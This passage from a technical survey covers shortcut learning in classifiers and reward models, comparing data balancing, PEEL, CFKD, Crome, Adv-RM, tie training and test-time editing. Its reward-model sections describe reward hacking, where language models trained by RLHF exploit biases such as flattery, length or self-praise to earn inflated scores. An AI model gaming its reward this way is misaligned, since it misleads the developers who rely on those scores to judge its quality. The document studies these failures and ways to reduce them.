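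Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested how much other methods depend on these labels. They compared JTT and group DRO with two simple ways of balancing the data, drawing examples from each class or group equally often and discarding examples until all classes or groups are the same size. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each.

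The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5 | 57.9 | 39 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 | 74 |
| Classes drawn equally often | no | 76.2 | 63.1 | 39 |
| Classes cut to equal size | no | 69.6 | 45.2 | 19 |
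| Groups drawn equally often | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 33 |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 39 |

Sampling each class equally often did better than JTT and took about half the time. Cutting the groups to equal size came within 1.7 points of group DRO and took about an eighth of the time. On Waterbirds, cutting the groups leaves only 224 training images, but worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO.

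Group labels helped more in tuning than in training. Standard training tuned with group labels scored 73.5%, more than any method tuned without them. Even group DRO, which used the group label of every training example, reached 65.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

Simple balancing worked well, with two clear exceptions. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0% and the next-best method 69.6%. Only about 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, and cutting the groups to equal size discards more than 95% of the data to remove this one shortcut. On CivilComments, cutting the classes to equal size gave 51.2%, ten points below standard training, possibly because it discarded many of the rare examples. Idrissi and colleagues advise against that method.

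The comparison may be a little unfair to JTT, which has two more settings than standard training, so 50 random combinations cover its options less well. JTT scored 75.6% on CelebA, below the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported, and its score varied a lot between runs.

Some methods do well without any group labels. Alavi fixed PEEL's settings in advance and always kept the model from the last training pass. ShortcutProbe chooses its settings by ordinary accuracy on held-out data, and in Alavi's tests it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%. Instead of group labels, PEEL needs a list of candidate edits and a way to make them without changing the core feature.

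Another option is to label a small validation set, since JTT did as well with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set as with all of it. But half the examples in that set are counterexamples, so a tenth contains about 60. Finding 60 counterexamples in data with the training set's proportions would take about 1,200 labels.

### Four stopping rules

PEEL stops when no edit matters more than an irrelevant one. In Alavi's simulations of the linear model, this rule never ended the process before every shortcut was covered.

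One of the five runs on cats and dogs shows why it is worth testing again after retraining. The first network hardly used the faint stripe pattern. Editing the stripes moved its score by 0.08, while an irrelevant edit moved it by 0.93, so PEEL covered only the other three shortcuts. The retrained network had switched to the stripes. Editing them moved its score by 2.97, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.8%. After PEEL covered the stripes too, worst-group accuracy rose to 65.3%.

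The rule can stop too early if the list of candidates omits a shortcut or if a shortcut's edits fail the audit, as happened with gender on CelebA. It can also miss a weak shortcut if the irrelevant edits are too disruptive. In another run, the weakest shortcut moved the score only slightly more than the strongest irrelevant edit did (1.42 versus 1.24).

The process can run too long because it covers every shortcut the model uses, even when the core feature already outweighs those that remain. Each additional type of edit takes time, may lower accuracy on ordinary data, and can introduce false accepts. Weak irrelevant edits also prolong the process. When Alavi added the same-type placebo to the comparison, the number of tests that still flagged edits already covered by the training data fell from 9 of 28 to zero.

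**The selector stops improving.** Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation stops when further training no longer improves the selector carried over from the previous round. This shows that the selector is stable, but not that it picks the right sentences. A selector that always picks the sentence about taste can be as stable as one that always picks the sentence about smell, and the validation reviews contain the same correlation as the training reviews. The procedure can therefore stop early with a selector that picks the wrong feature. It could also run too long if a newly initialised selector happens to have a slightly lower validation loss in each round.

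Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) measures progress by feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts, and keeps the model with the highest feedback accuracy.

This measure can be high from the start if the teacher relies on the same shortcut as the model, or if the image generator changes the bird and the background together. The process then stops too early. If the generator often produces faint noise instead of meaningful changes, the teacher rejects those edits however good the model is, and the process may continue for no benefit. With 100 edits and a true share of 80%, chance alone can make the measured share 8 points too high or too low.

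Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to decide how long to retrain the network after a single round. In a version of Camelyon17 with only one minority group, the model they selected had the same average group accuracy as the original, 75.4%, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The usual rule in ordinary training is to stop when held-out accuracy levels off, but the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues shows how this can mislead. Adversarial data overtook ordinary data only after the fourth round, so someone who stopped at that round would have chosen the wrong kind of data. Following the rule could also have prolonged data collection too much, since accuracy on new questions about the same ten passages kept rising although the final models did no better on other texts.

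Progress can be even harder to see when there are several shortcuts. In one run on cats and dogs, Alavi covered one shortcut per round. Worst-group accuracy started at zero and was 0.2%, 2.0%, 22.2% and 74.5% after the four rounds. A rule that required a gain of at least two points would have stopped after the first round. Accuracy on ordinary validation images would have been an even worse guide, because it falls as the model stops using shortcuts that work on those images.

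Worst-group loss is a better signal in such cases. It fell for all 32 ways of covering one more shortcut, while worst-group accuracy rose for only 66% of them. Unlike PEEL's rule, though, measuring this loss requires group labels.

### An upper bound on the error after editing

When PEEL stops, it also reports an upper bound on the final model's error rate on edited data:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \hat e+\varepsilon_1+\max_t\frac{\hat\Gamma_t+\varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta_t}.$$

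The maximum is over edit types $t$. The values below are for background replacement in one of Alavi's models for the watermarked version of Waterbirds, using 2,897 test images.

- $\hat e$ is the error rate on unedited images, 1.4%.
- $\varepsilon_1$ allows for chance in that estimate, 2.7 points.
- $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the share of accepted edits that change the model's prediction, 1.2%.
- $\varepsilon_2$ allows for chance in that share, 2.9 points.
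- $\bar\delta_t$ is the upper bound on the false accept rate, 9.1%. It comes from an audit of 50 edits without an error, and it is higher than the 5.8% in the section on labels because the whole calculation has to hold with 95% confidence.

The bound is therefore 1.4 + 2.7 + (1.2 + 2.9)/0.909 ≈ 8.6%.

A model can misclassify a correctly edited image only if it misclassified the original or if the edit changed its prediction, so the sum of the two rates is an upper limit. Dividing by $1-\bar\delta_t$ covers the worst case, in which every changed prediction came from a valid edit rather than a false accept.

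Each allowance for chance has the form $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\beta$ is the accepted risk that the estimate is off by more than the allowance.

For the five models trained with PEEL, the bounds ranged from 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error rates ranged from 1.6% to 1.8%. The allowances for chance account for most of the difference. With ten times as many images and the same error rates, the bound in the example would fall from 8.6% to about 4.6%.

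A model with a low bound can still do poorly on the worst group. For the models from standard training, the bound was at most 14.9%, but their error rate was 33.5% on images where both the background and the watermark mislead. The bound covers images in which one feature varies at random and so still matches the label half the time, whereas in the worst group both features always point to the wrong label.

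It also does not cover shortcuts outside the list of edits, or several edits applied at once. In one simulation, two edits changed the prediction in 24% and 19.5% of cases when applied separately, but the error rate was 100% when both were applied together.

The bound also assumes that the validator is no more likely to reject a valid edit when that edit changes the model's prediction. When Alavi simulated a validator that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the prediction, the true error exceeded the bound in 98% of runs. The images and the audit must also be new, because those used to find the shortcuts have already influenced the model.

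### Two comparisons from 2026

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under difficult conditions. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. They made two versions of each of these datasets, one with a single minority group and one with two. The fifth dataset, the ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions. For each version, all methods started from the same network.

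The table averages their results over the nine versions. The methods other than CFKD had correct group labels.

| | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Times ranked first by average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
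| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on the standard benchmarks. It had only 32 balanced images to train on, except on the follicles, where it had 372 and came second. CFKD and RR-ClArC, the two best methods overall, failed to raise average group accuracy on the version of Camelyon17 with one minority group. P-ClArC and group DRO raised average group accuracy on all nine versions, although often only slightly.

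Group labels from an automatic tool were much less reliable. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions that influenced the network's decision, but it produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with these labels reached 68.8% accuracy, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On one version of the squares, though, it was more accurate with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the correct ones (79.6%). The researchers attribute such reversals to choosing models with only two validation images per minority group.

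CFKD's first place is weaker evidence than it seems. Its teacher was again an oracle, and the five CFKD results that overlap with the 2025 paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues match to one decimal place, so they probably come from the same runs. Only the four versions with one minority group add new evidence on CFKD, and CFKD came first on two of them.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing the data with methods that change what the network learns. The shortcuts were stroke thickness in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and an artificial one in retinal scans.

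To rebalance the data, they repeated images from the rarer groups. Another method, adversarial training, penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the shortcut from its internal representation. The remaining methods split the representation into one part for the label, $z_1$, and one for the shortcut, $z_2$. They minimise

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $D$ is a penalty meant to make the two parts independent and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The researchers tried three penalties: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. The last of these is an odd choice, because it measures whether two distributions differ. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical, the penalty would be close to zero even though they were completely dependent.

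The methods improved classification when the shortcut was strong in training. The best models combined rebalancing with a change to the representation, and did better than rebalancing alone with a similar amount of computation. Müller and Berens also found differences between the representations that classification accuracy did not reveal, so it may be worth testing whether the shortcut can still be predicted from the representation, as well as measuring accuracy for each group. All these methods need a shortcut label for every training image, so the study doesn't show what to do when the shortcut is unknown.

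### What to report

A report on an iterative method should include at least the following:

- **Accuracy and the number of test images for every group.** On one version of the hair colour task, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points higher than CFKD's, but the group had 165 test images, so the difference was six images.
- **Results from several random seeds.** Each run should repeat the whole loop, including the search for shortcuts and the editing. On Alavi's cats and dogs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 50.1% over five seeds.
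- **Results on a test set that no round has touched.** Nobody should have used it to find shortcuts, choose settings or decide when to stop. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the smallest group, and the validation set contains 50 images from it. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average by chance.
- **The information used for tuning.** This includes group labels, the number of settings tried for each method, and any knowledge of the shortcuts.
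- **The cost of each round in computing time and human work.** On Waterbirds, finding the shortcuts from the model's mistakes and retraining took Alavi about 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.09 hours for standard training. That figure includes no human time, because the audits were automatic.

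## Using these methods on reward models and fine-tuned language models

The classifiers in the earlier sections produce the final answer themselves, but developers use a *reward model* to train another model. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. To train it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have a person or a language model pick the better one. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

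The usual loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs, and any feature that is more common in preferred answers can become a shortcut. Typical examples are length, bullet points and flattery.

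Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The preferred answer gives the right time and is long, with bullet points. The rejected answer gives the wrong time in one short sentence. If a simple reward model adds up one weight each for correctness, length and bullet points, every training step on this pair raises all three weights equally. Once the scores differ by 2, each weight is 2/3. The model then scores a short, plain, correct answer 2/3 and a long, bulleted, wrong one 4/3, so it assigns a 66% probability to the wrong answer being better. Other pairs can correct this only if they separate correctness from format.

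A shortcut that rarely matters in the preference data can still do great harm, because training rewards the language model for finding answers that score too highly. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases in a language model used as the judge. When the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, its scores kept rising during training while scores without the bias levelled off or fell. No hacking appeared in two other settings, possibly because the model being trained rarely produced the favoured behaviour, so training had little chance to reinforce it.

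### Crome: better, worse and equal answers

Crome applies counterfactual augmentation to preference pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, started with about 60,000 pairs and expanded them as follows:

1. A language model lists five attributes that should decide the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one attribute and preferred answers to make one attribute worse. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original.
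3. The procedure matches pairs of answers with an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. If neither answer has anything to do with the prompt, bullet points shouldn't make one of them better.
4. A filter removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well.
5. A new reward model trains on the original and remaining new pairs.

For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

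where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when the scores are equal.

The filter keeps a pair if $|p-t|>0.2$, where $p$ is the probability the ordinary reward model gives to the second answer being better. The target $t$ is 1 if the second answer is better, 0 if the first is, and 0.5 for a tie. The filter drops a pair if the model gives the better answer a probability of 85%, but keeps it at 70%. It keeps a tie if $p$ is below 0.3 or above 0.7. As with the error set in Just Train Twice, selecting pairs where the model disagrees with the label also favours wrong labels, such as when an "improved" answer is actually worse. Automatic quality checks are meant to catch these.

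This approach doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts, but the language model must correctly identify what should matter. In one worked example, the model listed "format" and gave it 15% of the total importance. This was reasonable because the user had asked for a table, but doing the same for most questions would be a mistake.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model picked the better answer. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made with answers to other prompts, and its final dataset is about as large as Crome's. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench changes RewardBench's examples in ways that mostly preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

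| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the original data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| – difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| – safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| – reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome hardly changed accuracy on the original kind of data, so a developer who checked only that would have seen no reason to use it. Its gains elsewhere are large compared with the variation between three runs, but they depend partly on the language model that writes the new answers. With a weaker model, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points.

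Srivastava and colleagues ran one round and used the resulting reward model to choose the best of $N$ answers written by a language model. They did not use it to train a language model. With 32 answers per prompt, a judge preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and preferred the ordinary model's choice in 22%.

On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, attacks succeeded more often with all three reward models when there were more answers to choose from. With Crome, the success rate rose from 32.2% with two answers to 39.4% with 32. With the ordinary reward model, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. Crome therefore reduced the problem without removing it, and full training usually optimizes against a reward model more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does.

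### Searching for failures in rounds

Another approach is to search for answers that the current reward model scores wrongly. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build these answers word by word. At each step, they take the most likely next words from a model trained to give good answers and choose the one that most lowers the reward, which can produce a good answer with a low score. They can also get a bad answer with a high score by using a model trained to give bad answers and choosing the word that most raises the reward.

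Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggests that these influence the reward model most. Just Train Twice would instead choose the pairs with the highest loss. After one round of retraining, the reward model was on average more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and remained about as accurate on ordinary pairs. They also used the retrained reward model to train language models and found no loss of quality.

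Adv-RM repeats the search. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model, the attacker, to find failures:

1. The attacker earns $R_1-\lambda R_2$ for an answer, where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model. $R_1$ must also exceed the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt.
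2. A filter keeps answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
3. Each remaining answer becomes the rejected half of a new pair, with an ordinary answer of above-average score as the preferred half.
4. About 1,000 such pairs join the training data, and a new reward model trains from scratch.
5. The attacker trains again on the new reward model. The process stops when it no longer succeeds, which happened after two rounds.

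The attacks exposed crude weaknesses in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the failures, respectively. Adv-RM adds its pairs to the training data without human checks, so it can also add failures that judges would not confirm. It also misses any failure that both reward models share, just as a validator can miss a shortcut it shares with the classifier.

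With the improved reward model, a language model could train for two to three times as many steps before it became worse than when it started. Its best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. Two rounds gave the best results, and adding far more than 1,000 pairs made them worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

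Meeting Adv-RM's stopping rule shows only that its attacker can't find more failures. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a case in which a different search did find more. The researchers identified the behaviours that a language model had exploited during training, built new preference pairs from its answers and retrained the reward model. A language model trained with the new reward model hacked it too, mostly in different ways, which is the Whac-A-Mole problem again. They recommend detecting and penalising such behaviour while the language model trains, without retraining the reward model. But they retrained the reward model only once, so their experiment can't show whether further rounds would have helped.

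A longer experiment suggests that they might. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) ran five rounds of data augmentation. In each round, the current language model answered 2,560 new prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added the rankings to the preference data, retrained the reward model, and trained the original language model again. An unwanted bias spread rapidly during training in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and was largely under control in the fifth. Someone who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the method didn't work. The drawback was that the language model's answers also gained less in quality.

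### Training on ties

Searching for failures only helps fix the ones someone finds, but *tie training* is meant to weaken unknown shortcuts as well. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) proposes adding pairs of equally good answers to the training data and randomly labelling one answer in each pair as better.

Their theory concerns *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as its reward,

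$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $\beta$ a constant.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that DPO gives shortcuts some weight even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. This can happen when preferred answers have more of the shortcut on average, or when differences in the shortcut correlate with differences in a core feature. More data of the same kind changes neither cause. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy with reversed shortcuts stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

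Training a reward model on pairs of equally good answers with random labels reduces the difference between their rewards. Suppose one answer is more flattering and gets a reward 2 points higher. The model already gives a probability of 88% to the label that favours the flattering answer, so that label causes only a small update, with a strength of 0.12. The other label causes an update with a strength of 0.88 in the opposite direction. On average, training reduces the difference with a strength of 0.38. Core features are the same in both answers, so the tie doesn't affect their weights.

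To test this on a language model, Thornley and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. In training, irrelevant details, such as the street number and the building's age, correlated almost perfectly with quality. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
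|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in the shortcuts | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in the shortcuts | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The last two rows use the same number of ties, so the 10-point difference under reversed correlation must come from the kind of tie. The other 13 points are harder to explain, because even the less informative ties differed somewhat in the shortcuts and also added data. Thornley and colleagues argue that extra data can't be the reason, since it didn't help the neural network. A language model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs would have been a better control.

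Tie training doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but the two items in each pair must be equally good. It is easy to invent equally good hotels. With real answers, a judge who likes flattery may rate a flattering answer equal to a better one, and training on that tie would weaken a core feature. Ties can also do harm for other reasons. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced performance in translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this.

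Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same reward. They therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, measure the difference in reward for each tie, and choose the ties with the largest differences. In their simplified model, this is the best rule that uses only these differences, if the ties vary in the same way as the training data. A rule that estimates each tie's effect on the model's reliance on shortcuts takes more compute and did no better on language models.

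On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis in an answer, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Unlike many comparisons in this literature, this one uses the same number of examples and changes only how they are selected. However, it tests only one round, and the researchers made the ties by changing features they knew to be irrelevant. In real data, a large difference in reward may mean that the answers aren't equally good, so selecting pairs with large differences would favour false ties.

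If the shortcut is known, ties can be labelled to counteract it instead of at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the answer with less of the shortcut as better in every tie, and weights the ties to cancel the shortcut's average advantage in the ordinary pairs. Random labels leave that advantage in place and only weaken its effect. But unlike random labels, labelling in one direction can introduce a new bias if the weights are wrong.

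### Predicting which feature a model will follow

When two features always occur together in the training data, it may be possible to predict which one a language model will learn. In one series of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort texts into two classes. For example, in one experiment the first class was computer code with Spanish text and the second was English prose. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and code with English text, it sorted them by language.

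They repeated this with 37 features in 663 combinations, each with the features paired both ways round. A single number per feature, its *strength*, predicted most of the results. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts how clearly the model will follow the stronger feature. For example, if two features had strengths of 6 and 2, the predicted log-odds would be 4, or a 98% probability in favour of the first. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time and calculated the strengths from the rest. These correctly predicted which feature the model would favour for 92.4% of the pairs.

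Language and *leetspeak*, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect sycophancy is therefore likely to learn almost any consistent difference in style between the two classes instead. Researchers could use strengths like these to help decide which correlations to remove first.

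Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it. This hardly helped *probes*, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Features also ranked differently in strength for probes, so a rating applies only to one training method. Even for fine-tuning, one number isn't always enough, because with some pairs, including sycophancy and hedging, reversing which values occurred together changed which feature won. AI agents carried out most of this work. The lead researcher thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%.

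### Editing the input instead of the training data

All these methods require training a model, which many users of language models can't do. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* avoids this by averaging a model's predictions over edited copies of each input. In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The method makes three copies, in which the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it's incorrect or is unsure. The original opinion then no longer affects the result.

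The main proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that the edits change only the shortcut, and that the shortcut and the core content are independent once the label is known. The model's log-odds for an input with shortcut value $s$ are then

$$\text{log-odds from the core content}+\log\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)},$$

where $Y$ is the label. The second term is the same for every input with that value of $s$, so a simple average over all values keeps the inputs in the right order. The average ranks them as well as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut.

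The probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose a model classifies people as attorneys or paralegals, and in training 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. If the description of someone's work implies a 70% chance that they are an attorney, the model gives 98% for the version about a man and 11% for the version about a woman. The average is 54%, which is correctly above 50% but too far below 70%.

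Weighting each copy by the probability the language model assigns to its text can correct this, but only if those probabilities match the training data and the edits are equally natural. The full method, Select-CTTA, uses these weights only if three checks on unlabelled inputs show that the shortcut is strong, the weight isn't almost all on one value, and the weights agree with the model's classifications. Otherwise it uses the simple average.

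The table gives the AUC, averaged over six language models, where 0.5 is what random guessing would score. The test data reversed the correlation. Some models were fine-tuned to predict the whole text, and others to predict only the label.

| Task and fine-tuning | No edits | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
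| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

Editing the input beat or nearly matched balanced training in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, maths with label-only fine-tuning, it was 0.115 behind. A likely reason is that averaging can remove the influence of the user's opinion but can't teach the model to check the maths, which it may not have learned to do because the opinion predicted the label so well.

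Test-time editing is therefore most useful when someone can't retrain the model but knows the shortcut and can reliably edit it in the input. The simple average needs only the model's predicted probabilities, while the weighted version also needs the probability of the input text, which many commercial services don't provide. Each input requires several predictions and often an edit by another language model, so retraining once may take less compute for a heavily used system. Test-time editing doesn't reduce the effect of shortcuts that nobody has thought to edit.
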